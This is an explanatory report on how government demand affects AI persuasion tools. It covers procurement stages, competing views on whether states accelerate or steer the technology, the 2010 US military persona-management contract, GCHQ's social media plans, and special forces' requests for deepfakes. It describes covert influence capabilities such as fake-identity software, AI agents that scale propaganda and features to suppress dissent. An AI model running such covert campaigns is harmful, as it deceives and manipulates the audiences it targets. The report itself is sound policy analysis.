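# Government demand and the development of AI persuasion tools

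## What governments buy when they buy influence, and how a buyer can speed up a technology

AI persuasion tools are programs that do some or all of the work of studying an audience, composing messages for it and delivering them. Advertisers, political campaigns, armed forces and intelligence agencies use them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have also paid for more unusual software, such as programs for running false online identities. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this government money produces dangerous tools sooner, or in a worse form, than advertising and general AI development would have without it. Much of the disagreement is about what can be proved from a contract or a leaked document.

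### The terms

An influence activity is a deliberate attempt to affect what a person or group thinks, feels or does. This definition follows *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, a July 2025 brief from RAND, a research organisation that does a good deal of the Pentagon's policy analysis. The definition is broad enough to include an anti-smoking poster, and it does not require deceit.

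Military information support operations (MISO) are influence activities that the US military aims at foreign audiences. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025) shows a simple example, two Army sergeants dropping leaflets over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, in April 2006. Such work was then called psychological operations, or PSYOP. The Pentagon adopted "MISO" in 2010, partly to shed the older term's bad associations, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the change in December 2025. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), treats the two names as interchangeable, and older statutes still use "MISO". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some services had gone back to "PSYOP" well before the order.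 A search of the contract records therefore has to include both terms.

Persona management software lets one operator create and run many false online identities, each with its own history. An employee might post as a student in one city and as a retired engineer in another on the same day, while the software keeps their biographies separate.

Audience modelling means using data to describe, segment or simulate a population in order to predict how it will respond to messages. In a simple case, analysts sort a province's residents by language, age and news habits to estimate which of them will obey a curfew notice. Much of the data is sold openly. Marcellino, Schwille and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace*, found that US Army units were buying data feeds and analysis tools ad hoc, with no single office in charge.

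Automated influence is influence activity in which software, rather than a person, chooses, writes or places the messages. For example, a program might watch for posts about a naval exercise, draft replies and publish them overnight. An agentic system, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human instruction, could run that whole sequence. The definition also covers much ordinary online advertising, where software decides who sees which advertisement. These tools are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. This makes them awkward to regulate through export controls, which legally require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad.

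### What each stage of buying proves

Procurement is the process by which a government states a need, invites offers and buys. It produces documents, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

Buying begins with published wish lists and requests for information, in which officials tell firms what they would like and learn what firms could supply. Under the standard US clause for such requests, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Request for Information or Solicitation for Planning Purposes* (1997), officials tell firms that no contract will follow directly from the request, and they treat replies as information only. A wish list is therefore good evidence of what officials want, but no evidence that the capability exists or that anyone has used it. The US Special Operations Command paper behind The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) is such a wish list. It describes what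 the command hoped to buy within five to seven years, including AI agents to increase the scale of influence operations.

A research grant pays a university or a company to study a problem. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) distinguishes grants from research and development (R&D) contracts. A grant usually requires only best effort, sets no precise timetable and pays in advance. An R&D contract has milestones and deliverables, and US rules allow one only when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own use. Either award shows that officials funded work on a question. A contract also shows that they wanted a product, though it does not show that the research worked. Most government R&D money for American business comes through contracts, which provided $37.5 billion in 2015, compared with $3.6 billion from grants.

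A prototype agreement pays a firm to build a trial version. In the US military it is often an "other transaction agreement", a deal that officials negotiate outside the standard federal purchasing rules. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through these agreements in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon could not say how many of the prototypes led to production, because it does not systematically link standard production contracts to the prototypes that preceded them. It does track follow-on work under other transaction agreements, which came to $2 billion that year.

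The legal meaning of "prototype" is also loose. It includes a proof of concept, a model, or a novel application of commercial technology to defence, so an agreement may cover a real invention or a slightly adapted commercial product. An agreement's stated purpose can be vague too. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) counts among these agreements the 2025 awards, worth up to $800 million in total, for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype AI agents for "a variety of mission areas". It is unclear from that phrase whether influence was one of those areas.

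Under a service contract, the government pays for a working product or for people to operate one. These contracts are the best evidence of use in ordinary public documents, because the supplier has to deliver something, but they don't show what messages went out, who saw them or whether anyone changed their mind. Some of these purchases are small and quick. RAND describes military units buying off-the-shelf tools from their operating budgets, with a short approval chain, yearly renewals and a fair amount of duplication. A renewal suggests that the unit found the tool worth keeping, but it is weak evidence that the tool persuaded anybody.

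A government venture fund invests in a young company instead of ordering its product. The best-known is In-Q-Tel, which the CIA helped to set up in 1999. An investment shows that officials think a technology may become useful to them, but not that any agency has bought it. Private investors usually put in money as well, so it is hard to say how much of what the company later builds is due to the government.

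### How a buyer moves a technology

The most direct way for a government to speed up a technology is to pay for research that firms would not fund themselves. Toh and Ayoub trace parts of Google's search engine to work that the Pentagon funded to help intelligence agencies organise internet data, and Apple's assistant Siri to a 2002 programme on military decision-making. These are cases of spillover, in which tools, skills or staff that one buyer paid for pass to other users. They show where some of the early money came from, but web search and voice assistants might have appeared without it.

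A buyer can also guarantee a market. The government then need not pay for all the research, because a firm that expects a large order will spend its own money to win it. In the sample that Belenzon and Cioaca studied, contractors received on average $93 million a year in later procurement contracts, against $18 million in R&D contracts. The research award in effect lets a firm compete for the larger contracts. They give the example of NASA, which in 2021 chose SpaceX alone to continue work on a lunar lander. Blue Origin, the losing firm, offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the competition. By the same logic, a wish list that commits no money might lead a company to start work if it believes that an order will follow.

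Toh and Ayoub observe that the military also needs custom features that are rare in the commercial market, such as the ability to handle classified information. For influence work, the most likely such feature is concealment. An advertiser normally wants the audience to remember the brand, but a covert campaign is compromised once the audience learns who is behind it. Some businesses also hide their role, however, when they pay for fake reviews and sham grassroots movements.

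How much any of this matters depends on additionality, the part of a technology's progress that would not have happened without a given buyer's money. Suppose a government adds $10 million to firms' research contracts, and the firms spend all of it on research. The additional research is $10 million if the firms leave their own research budgets alone, and zero if they cut those budgets by $10 million. Belenzon and Cioaca estimate that firms would raise their own spending by $4.7 million in this case, which would bring the total to $14.7 million. Their estimate is an average for publicly traded US firms dealing with all kinds of federal agencies between 1980 and 2015. It excludes privately held companies, and because it covers products as different as spacecraft and office software, it may fit persuasion tools badly.

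Additional money can speed up a technology's development or change its direction. An army's money might, for example, produce a good audience simulator in 2027 that advertisers would otherwise have built in 2030. It might instead pay for a version that conceals its sponsor, which no advertiser would have ordered. Showing that the money sped up development requires an estimate of when commercial firms would have got there unaided, which is always partly guesswork. A change of direction is easier to document because the unusual feature appears in the specifications, but somebody still has to check whether the firm built it and whether commercial buyers really had no interest in it.

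Speeding up a technology may matter even though the effect disappears once commercial development catches up. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues argue in *Differential technology development* that risk depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive, and that governments can sometimes change that order, including through their choice of what research to fund. On that view, a persuasion tool that arrives three years early does the most damage if the means of detecting it don't also arrive early.

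### What makes a persuasion capability risky

Most persuasion is harmless, but it becomes a problem when the source is hidden, because people who do not know who is speaking cannot allow for the speaker's interests. According to DefenseScoop, Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had begun a secret campaign in 2020 that used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines. Filipino readers would have had good reason to doubt the posts if they had known they came from China's main military rival.

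AI most obviously changes the scale of influence work. According to RAND, generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) mostly helps influence staff do more of what they already do, and do it faster, including writing messages, studying audiences and running social media campaigns. Producing text so easily also makes it practical to address people one at a time. In 2023 comments to a US Senate forum, quoted by The Intercept, Jessica Brandt of the Brookings Institution said she expected language models to make campaigns more personal and therefore more persuasive. Senders also benefit when only one person sees a message, because nobody else is there to contradict it.

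None of this matters much unless the messages measurably change minds, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Intercept cites a 2024 experiment in *PNAS Nexus* in which text from language models persuaded American readers nearly as well as real covert propaganda from abroad. But a network of fake accounts run by US Central Command, which researchers exposed in 2022, never found much of an audience. The network had very little influence even though it hid its source, whereas anyone could see whose aircraft had dropped the Helmand leaflets.

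Influence campaigns are also harder to defend when they target whole civilian populations rather than soldiers. Andrew Lohn, a former director for emerging technology at the US National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not be so concerned if foreign soldiers were misled about when a raid would come and from which direction.

### The limits of the record

An unknown share of the evidence is secret. Toh and Ayoub point out that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. The military's inventories of its AI systems are also secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. According to *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), secrecy about what defence research produces is one reason economists know so little about how military spending affects innovation in general.

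Unclassified deals can also be opaque. Officials must enter prototype agreements in the federal procurement database, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. But GAO's figures show that about half of the prototype money from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went through consortia. A consortium is a group of firms under a managing organisation, and the database may list that organisation as the vendor. Advanced Technology International, the largest vendor in GAO's ranking, is listed with $15.5 billion, most of which it passed on to other organisations.

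The US government may disclose less about its contracts in future. A rule that regulators proposed in June 2026 would make public announcements of large contract awards optional, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). A notice would still appear on the government's contracting website, but it would have to include only a description of the purchase, the contracting office, the recipient, the amount and the date. In November 2026 outside experts were urging the Pentagon's newly renamed AI office to share the kind of information its predecessor had supplied, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

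Leaks fill some of the gaps, but their readers seldom know what the leaker left out, or whether a file describes a finished product or a sales pitch. A company that privately tells officials it can reshape public opinion has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

The United States discloses far more about its purchases than other states do. More of the evidence about Russia and China comes from outsiders who catch a campaign in progress. Outsiders found both of RAND's foreign examples. The research group EU DisinfoLab exposed Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that used cloned news sites, and the analytics firm Graphika identified Spamouflage, a Chinese network of fake accounts. American documents reveal much about what officials wanted and paid for but little about what they then did with it, while the evidence on Russia and China tends to cover the campaigns better than the purchases behind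 them. A count of documents would therefore make the United States look like the largest buyer whether or not it is.

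## Four views of who drives the technology

Researchers, officials and contractors draw different conclusions from much the same evidence about how government money affects persuasion technology. Some believe that states speed up its most dangerous forms, because they pay for features that other buyers don't want. Others believe that advertising and general AI development determine how fast the technology advances, and that the state buys it late. Many people in and around the US military care less about who started it, and say that the state has to buy because its rivals already have. A fourth view is that state money barely changes the speed of the work but does change what firms build. Few of these people set out to measure what would have happened without government money, and several hold parts of more than one view.

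### The state as a distinctive accelerator

On this view, covert campaigns need features that ordinary businesses do not. US Special Operations Command's wish list, for instance, included software that could "suppress dissenting arguments" and look into the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit its messages. A shoe company that bought software to do this to its critics would take a serious legal and commercial risk, much greater than an army operating abroad would. If states are the only customers willing to pay for covert and coercive features, firms would build those features later, or not at all, without state demand.

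Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that buyers cannot avoid the problem by calling a purchase defensive. She told The Intercept that "offensive and defensive uses are really two sides of the same coin". Software that finds a rival's posts, works out who is reading them and drafts replies can do the same with anybody's posts, so money for defence also pays for offence. Her remark is about what the technology can do, and does not establish that government money led to its being developed sooner.

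In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that debate about dual-use AI has concentrated on whether foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This focus, they say, has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. The paper is not about persuasion, but audience modelling uses much the same personal data as these military uses. In June 2026 comments reposted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that the data that firms scrape from the web or buy from brokers to train commercial models also helps states monitor people.

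Emma Briant, a scholar of propaganda, focuses more on people and skills than on software. Her main case is SCL, a British group that worked for armed forces and was the parent of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. A former commander of a British military psychological operations group played a lead role in SCL's defence work. In an openDemocracy article, Briant wrote that if governments really did not know the firm was taking skills from counter-terrorism into "divisive elections around the world", that was a huge failing. Her forthcoming book, *Propaganda Machine*, argues more broadly that laws from the War on Terror allowed a global influence industry to grow. On Democracy Now!, she asked how anyone would know if military technology and data had reached an authoritarian government. Another openDemocracy article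 argues in its title that Cambridge Analytica "is what happens when you privatise military propaganda". On this account, the state speeds up development mainly by paying people to practise skills that they then use for other clients.

### Commerce first, with the state as a late customer

People who think commerce drives the technology point first to the companies that build the models and hold the data. They can cite RAND's finding that AI mostly multiplies what influence staff can already do. RAND also found, in July 2025, that the Pentagon had not invested substantially in generative AI for influence work, and a customer that spends little on a technology is unlikely to drive it. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre on strategic communications, tested eight leading language models and concluded that someone could already build a convincing automated persona system from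 commercially available technology.

Some people who want the Pentagon to spend more also think the tools come from the commercial sector. In *America is Being Out-Gunned in Cognitive Warfare*, Branch, Tyler and colleagues (2025) write that the Pentagon has a chance to "weaponize the best of the commercial marketing sector". Their examples are faster content production, deepfakes, and software that plans and places media in real time. Austin Branch, the Pentagon's senior director for information operations until 2013, and his colleagues evidently expect the military to adapt these tools rather than invent them.

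The US military was borrowing methods from advertising before generative AI. In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), Gavin Wilde, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recalls that US propaganda programmes in Afghanistan and elsewhere cost hundreds of millions of dollars and had mixed success. He quotes an assessment that they were "largely anchored in advertising and marketing styles of communication", with little matching investment in understanding the audience. Wilde thinks the belief that people can be decoded through their online data mainly benefits social media platforms and advertisers. He adds that the effect of digital advertising on what people buy is unsettled, so the military may have borrowed methods that did not work especially well for advertisers.

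Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, who once advised the Pentagon's policy office, doubts that automated campaigns work at all. He told The Intercept that Russia has used AI to automate its influence operations and that "the program is not very good". He thinks that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". One reason is that staff who know little about a complex country may rely on a model, whose answers will probably be what they already want to hear.

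If Brooking is right, dangerous progress isn't happening in the systems that states buy, which supports the commercial view. But if automated campaigns fail whoever runs them, commerce isn't producing dangerous persuasion either, and the argument about who drives it loses much of its point. He was also speaking in 2025, about the programs of that time. His point about flattering models may still apply to later programs, because it depends on how ignorant the staff are as well as on how good the software is.

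### Buying because rivals buy

William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, gives the shortest version of the rivalry argument. In 2023 he was lead author, with Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, of *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, a paper on Chinese astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. In 2025 he told The Intercept that state-affiliated groups in China had designed AI systems for "public opinion warfare", and that "countering those campaigns likely requires AI at-scale responses". The argument is that a team of human writers cannot keep up with a machine that answers thousands of people at once. The Special Operations Command document likewise says that the online world moves too fast for military staff.

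Erol Yayboke makes a fuller case for using these tools offensively in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. He argues that other writers have focused on defence and on the content of messages, when it matters just as much who receives a message and when. He proposes that AI agents identify which sources matter in a closed information space such as Russia's or China's, watch for shifts in what people there are discussing, and suggest to commanders when and where to send a message, which the agents could also write. Yayboke, who is also chief operating officer of the AI company FilterLabs.AI, says that commercial language models and search engines will not reliably find and analyse good sources on their own, which leaves room for specialised products.

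He proposes guardrails under which the United States would not use these tools at home or help break up the internet any further. He also wants humans to have several points of control, AI-made content never to encourage, condone or excuse harm to civilians, and operators to simulate likely outcomes to reduce that risk. Within those limits, he writes, the United States "does not have to play fair" with foreign targets who show no restraint of their own. None of his guardrails requires a message to name its sponsor.

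Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, and Brett Benson, both of Vanderbilt University, start from the same threat but call for a more defensive response. In a *New York Times* essay, also published by The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), they describe documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that they say used fake profiles and psychological profiling. GoLaxy denies this. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, Benson said that cost and human labour used to limit propaganda, and that the GoLaxy discovery "showed those limits no longer apply". Goldstein and Benson want researchers to map foreign operations, companies to get better at detecting synthetic content, and the FBI to help platforms find false personas. They also want the Defense Department to target foreign influence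 networks, but do not explain what that would involve.

Their proposal runs against recent US policy. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war* (2025), the Trump administration has cut back the offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns, including the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, on the grounds that officials had used them to censor Americans. The intelligence director's office says its core functions are unaffected. Much of the defensive work is moving to private firms, which some officials already relied on. Deric Palmer, who ran an Army programme to protect senior officials online, told Nextgov/FCW that his team of three dealt with 242,000 impersonating accounts in a year, often with contractors who automated the search. So a purely defensive policy would still create a market for software that reads and sorts large volumes of social media posts.

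The rivalry argument is now close to official doctrine. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the 2025 National Security Strategy treats "destructive propaganda" and "cultural subversion" as primary national security threats, and that the 2026 defence act orders the Pentagon to define "cognitive warfare". Joint Special Operations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025) argues that special operations forces must build AI-driven tools, such as real-time sentiment analysis, into their doctrine to outdo Russia and China.

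Sellers hold this view as well. Peraton's *Cognitive Warfare and the Battlefield for American Influence* (2026) describes the United States as outspent and outgunned, and recommends more funding and the company's own information system. Several of its sentences match those of Branch and colleagues almost word for word. Peraton (2021) announced an order worth up to $979 million, twice the size of the previous contract, to plan, carry out and assess information operations for US Central Command and its partners. Peraton's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the numbers carefully. Branch and colleagues report estimates that Russia and Iran each spend twice as much as the United States on cognitive warfare and that China spends ten times as much. They cite the same 2022 article for both the Russian and the Chinese figures, though its title refers only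 to Kremlin spending. They also say that the estimates are based on openly attributable media such as Chinese state television, which is very different from fake accounts.

### The reply that rivalry feeds itself

Critics of the rivalry argument say it helps create the threat it describes. Wilde writes that states which blame every unwelcome story on foreign manipulation are tempted to try such manipulation themselves, and that democracies risk "poorly imitating" their autocratic rivals. His example is Central Command's network of fake accounts, which looked a lot like the Russian behaviour that had outraged Washington in 2016.

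*How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values* (Brandt 2021) discusses Facebook's revelation in late 2020 that French and Russian networks of fake accounts had been arguing with each other in several African countries. The French network dated from 2018. Its operators posed as locals and answered Russian criticism of French foreign policy, although France's foreign ministry had warned against the "temptation of counter-propaganda". Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy said the two efforts "end up looking sort of the same". Brandt objects that replying in kind "allows autocrats to dictate the terms of the competition" and exposes citizens of the target countries to a second set of impostors. She would instead have democracies publish truthful material about autocratic failures, target the money that Russian elites keep in Western banks, and sometimes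 use cyber operations to disrupt the other side's campaigns.

Documents can also feed the loop. The Intercept noted that the capabilities on the Special Operations Command wish list closely resemble those that the GoLaxy papers reportedly describe. An official in Beijing who read the American document could make Marcellino's argument with the countries' names swapped. In remarks that the AI Now Institute published, Khlaaf says that talk of an arms race with China serves to boost the technology industry and deflect scrutiny of military AI, while companies win official favour by "promising unsubstantiated technologies". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the rush to adopt foundation models for defence is leading towards a "race to the bottom" in safety standards.

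Supporters of buying these tools can answer that restraint on one side does not bind the other. Brandt concedes that autocracies have the upper hand in the short run, since they control their own media, can exploit Western platforms freely and face few consequences for lying. A US special operations leader's warning, reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026), could be a reason to prepare for deception or a reason not to add to it. The evidence for a loop is also incomplete. If the American and Chinese militaries both became interested in automated influence after commercial language models improved, their programmes would look alike even if neither had copied the other.

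The argument that "we must buy because they do" is about what a government should do, so it could be correct regardless of who drives the technology. RAND, for example, provides evidence for the commercial view and also holds that the Pentagon needs AI to counter its adversaries.

### A change of direction more than of speed

No single writer makes the whole argument that states steer the technology without doing much to speed it up, but several make parts of it. RAND separates AI tools that the whole Pentagon can use, such as ChatGPT, from those that only influence staff need. Its example of a specialised tool is Ghost Machine, which the US Army developed to help operators deceive and influence enemy soldiers with cheap technology. The Pentagon is one of many ChatGPT customers and probably has little effect on when the next version appears, but the Army's demands shaped Ghost Machine.

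Wilde's history includes an older parallel. Between the world wars, American scholars presented research on media effects as a way for democracies to counter fascism, and later communism. After 1945, the Ford Foundation and other large donors shifted their funding from looser ways of studying behaviour to quantitative methods modelled on physics and chemistry. Wilde connects this period with the idea that a state could stockpile information and direct it at an opponent like a physical force. The episode shows that a funder can change what researchers look for, but because the Ford Foundation is private, it does not show that a government did so.

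A government that steers the technology could make it safer or less safe. It could write Yayboke's points of human control into its contracts and so pay for safer tools than a careless private buyer would. It could also pay for concealment and accept weaker safety tests, a risk raised in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Chatham House (2026) sees commercial AI firms moving deeper into national defence, a trend it calls "patriotic tech", and warns of a powerful "tech-military complex". Once the same engineers serve an army and the public, a feature ordered by the army could reach the commercial product without anybody deciding to transfer it. It would then also be harder to tell which customer had steered the firm.

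### What to expect if each view is right

Each view leads to different expectations about contracts, products and dates.

| View | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state accelerates | Covert or coercive features appear first in government orders; firms deliver them, and other users get them later | Commercial versions came first, or the firms never delivered |
| Commerce leads | State tools are adapted commercial products and improve when commercial models do | Purpose-built systems clearly outperform general models of the same date |
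| Rivalry compels | Purchases follow credible news of rivals' systems, and they reduce the harm those systems do | Purchases come before any such news, or leave rivals' campaigns as effective as ever |
| The state steers | State-funded tools arrive at about the same time as commercial ones but have different features | The features are the same, or the state's tools arrive years earlier |

A single product could provide evidence for more than one view. If an army ordered a persona system with unusual features and received it several years before any commercial equivalent, the features would support the steering view, but the early arrival would count against it and support the acceleration view.

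### The points that divide them

One dispute is over who first paid for software to run fake identities. If a government ordered it before any company sold it, the case that government demand sped up its development is stronger, although another buyer might have come along a year later. The answer depends largely on how one defines the product. Marketers have their own reasons to run many accounts from one desk, so a broad definition will tend to put commerce first. The state will tend to come first if the definition requires a detailed false life history for each account, which is a more specialised request.

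People also disagree about where persuasive power comes from. It may come mostly from general models that any subscriber can use, in which case the size of a military influence budget has little effect on how persuasive the messages are. Yayboke's argument implies that much of it comes from specialised work on sources, audiences and timing. If he is right, a buyer who pays for that work gets something a chatbot subscription does not provide.

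Public money may add to private research or replace it. Belenzon and Cioaca estimated an average increase, but it is unclear whether this holds for companies that sell influence software. Some of these companies have few customers apart from governments, so they may have little private research for public money to replace.

The argument that states create a wider danger requires that the tools both spread and work. A persuasive system that never leaves a classified unit can harm only that unit's targets, and even widespread use among political consultants would do little damage if nobody believed the messages. Briant's evidence is about spread, and shows that people took skills from defence work into elections. Brooking and Wilde doubt that the tools work.

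The last disagreement is about whether governments that buy these tools will follow rules on their use. A Special Operations Command spokesman told The Intercept that Pentagon policy requires human oversight and decision-making for all its AI tools, and that its online influence work does not target Americans. Yayboke's case for offence depends on the government keeping to such limits in practice. Branch and colleagues also want appropriate oversight, but propose "approval by default", under which an operation would go ahead if no reviewer objected within a set time. A government that keeps to its limits may be a safer customer than a private client who has none, but one that breaks them is more dangerous because of its money, secrecy and legal privileges.

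## Who paid first for software that runs fake identities

One of the best-documented early orders for persona management software came from the US military in 2010. Officials listed each requirement, and a spokesman later named the supplier and the price. These details help distinguish what the military wanted built from what it expected to buy ready-made.

### The notice of June 2010

On 22 June 2010 an Air Force contracting squadron at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida posted a notice titled "Persona Management Software", numbered RTB220610. The squadron wanted licences for 50 users with ten personas each, 500 false identities in all. Every persona needed a background, history, supporting details and online presence that were technically, culturally and geographically consistent. A user had to be able to run several personas from one workstation "without fear of being discovered by sophisticated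 adversaries" (procurement documents quoted in The Washington Times, 2011). The software would also show the user the time, weather and local news in the place where a persona supposedly lived. The squadron listed MacDill, Kabul and Baghdad as the places of work.

This was a "sources sought" notice, which officials use to find possible suppliers before they invite offers. Officials gave firms six days to reply, then extended the deadline to ten. Such a short deadline suggests officials thought some firms already had a product, or most of one. They also filed the notice under general information technology and software publishing, categories used for buying software rather than funding research.

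The list had six items, and the persona software was the only one without a brand name beside it. The other five mostly hid where users were connecting from or protected their computers, and for each the squadron named a product from Anonymizer, "or equal". Anonymizer was a San Diego company that made software for browsing the web anonymously. Government agencies were already using its services to mask undercover investigations, according to socalTECH's *Anonymizer Acquired By Abraxas* (2008). The squadron described one of the Anonymizer products on the list as helping agencies and companies manage lasting online personas.

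Officials named a supplier for the concealment but not for the characters. That is a hint that nobody was openly selling the characters in 2010, though officials may have left out a brand name for another reason, such as attracting more bidders.

### One purchase, not two

The Air Force's notice and the 2011 press coverage, including the Guardian's March report, concern the same purchase, a contract for US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Central Command has its headquarters at MacDill, where the Air Force helps with its contracting. Commander Bill Speaks, a Central Command spokesman, told Raw Story (2011) that the contract from the June filing had gone to the firm Ntrepid for $2,760,000. When he later complained to Boing Boing about its coverage (*US military launches Operation Sock Puppet*), he referred to "the persona management software contract" in the Guardian's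 story.

The paperwork also supports this. *Persona Management Software*, a freedom of information request by the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz (2011), lists the notice together with a contract numbered FA4814-10-C-0015. The "10" in this type of Pentagon contract number is the fiscal year, so the award probably dates from before October 2010, several months before reporters heard of it. Raw Story searched for other persona management contracts and found none, but its search would have missed a purchase under a different name.

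Reporters were suspicious because Ntrepid had not registered as an interested vendor on the government's contracting website. Speaks replied that bidders did not have to. It matters more that Ntrepid also marketed Anonymizer, which its chief technology officer, Lance Cottrell, had founded in 1995. The contract therefore went to the firm behind the products that the squadron had named. Officials may have written the list around a supplier they knew, or Ntrepid may just have been the obvious winner. Either way, the firm's existing products helped shape the government's request, which complicates the idea that the software was created because the government wanted it.

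The software may not have been finished when the press found out about it. The Washington Times wrote on 1 March 2011 that troops were using the program, while The Drum's *US admits engaging in social media subversion* described software still in development. If The Drum was right, public money paid for at least some of the work to build it.

The contract was small. If it kept to the numbers in the notice, it cost $5,520 per persona, including the network services. Its total value was less than 0.3 per cent of the $979 million order that Peraton later announced for information operations in the same command's region. A company would be unlikely to start a research programme for one sale of that size, although it might if it expected other commands and agencies to buy too.

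### What Central Command said it would not do

Speaks told Raw Story that the software was for secret social media work abroad, to counter propaganda from extremists and other enemies. The Drum reports that the languages included Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto, and that Speaks said Central Command would continue to put its own name on anything in English. He told The Washington Times that the command did not target US audiences or work on sites owned by US companies. In his statement to Boing Boing, he ruled out websites based in the United States and named Facebook and Twitter.

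These were a spokesman's statements of policy, and outsiders could not check them. The US military's fake accounts did eventually appear on American platforms. The network that researchers exposed in 2022 had used Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, according to Lawfare, a national security publication. No public evidence links those accounts to Ntrepid's software.

The Washington Times also reported that the military used its false identities to get into extremist groups' chat rooms and, in some cases, to spread disinformation there. Getting into a closed forum is closer to undercover police work than to advertising. This helps explain why the squadron wanted such full biographies, since a suspicious moderator may question a newcomer for weeks, while people who scroll past a comment rarely ask about its author's background.

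### Operation Earnest Voice

Operation Earnest Voice covers much more than the Ntrepid software, though press accounts often use the name for the software. General James Mattis (2011), then head of Central Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the operation "synchronizes and oversees all of our Information Operations activities". Its aims included disrupting the recruitment of suicide bombers and countering extremist propaganda. His predecessor, General David Petraeus (2010), had described it as a programme of traditional media, regional websites, blogging and audience analysis, without mentioning personas.

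If Central Command used the personas for information operations, they fell under Earnest Voice by definition. That does not make Earnest Voice a fake-account programme, and its budget does not measure what the military spent on fake accounts. Some of the military's web propaganda in those years was open about its source. Lawfare describes a Special Operations Command programme, launched around 2008, whose early foreign-language news sites acknowledged their US military sponsorship.

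Some people close to the military worried that the persona software would set an example for rivals. The Black Vault's *Operation Earnest Voice*, a page on a website that collects declassified files, reproduces a passage from a 2013 report by the Joint Special Operations University, which trains special forces. The passage warns that publicity about the software would amount to "an invitation to our adversaries and rivals to engage in similar uses". It also notes that Central Command had not disclosed how it would judge whether such operations worked. The warning is an early version of the argument that one country's use of these tools leads its rivals to adopt them, but it was a prediction and does not show that Russia or China copied anything.

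### GCHQ's plans for social media

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was considering similar methods in the same year. A GCHQ unit, the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, prepared a presentation for a 2010 conference of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies. The Intercept published it in 2014, along with other top-secret documents from the archive of Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor. In the presentation, the unit discussed how to use Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and other services as secret outlets for propaganda, and how to write messages that would go "viral". It described its job as "using online techniques to make something happen in the real or cyber world".

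How far GCHQ carried this out is unclear. The Intercept argues that the documents were more than wishful thinking, because the agencies held the conference to share breakthroughs and other news organisations had confirmed that one programme in the presentation was real. That programme, Royal Concierge, monitored hotel bookings to find diplomats. Its existence shows that at least one system in the presentation worked, but not that GCHQ had put the social media plans into practice. Anonymous sources had told NBC News that GCHQ had not used another technique in the presentation, which was to feed information to targets through unwitting journalists. GCHQ would not answer specific questions and said that all its work followed a strict legal framework.

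The presentation is good evidence that by 2010 intelligence officers wanted to influence people secretly through social media, and that allied agencies heard about it. But it isn't a purchasing record, so it is weak evidence of who paid for software. GCHQ has its own engineers and could have built what it needed without a contract that outsiders would see.

The US Agency for International Development hid its ownership of a platform instead of inventing people to post on somebody else's. The Associated Press revealed in 2014 that the agency had used secret shell companies to create a Twitter-like network for Cubans, and that contractors had gathered data on its users.

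### The requests for synthetic people

In the 2010 notice, human users had to speak for the personas. US special operations forces later made two requests for AI that could generate parts of the deception.

The earlier document is a February 2023 amendment to a broad agency announcement, a general invitation to submit research proposals. The Intercept published it as *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) and reported on it in *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023). According to The Decoder's *Deepfakes to be used by US military for propaganda*, Special Operations Command wanted technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". Among other things, it asked for a "next generation" of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) to produce messages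 for such operations.

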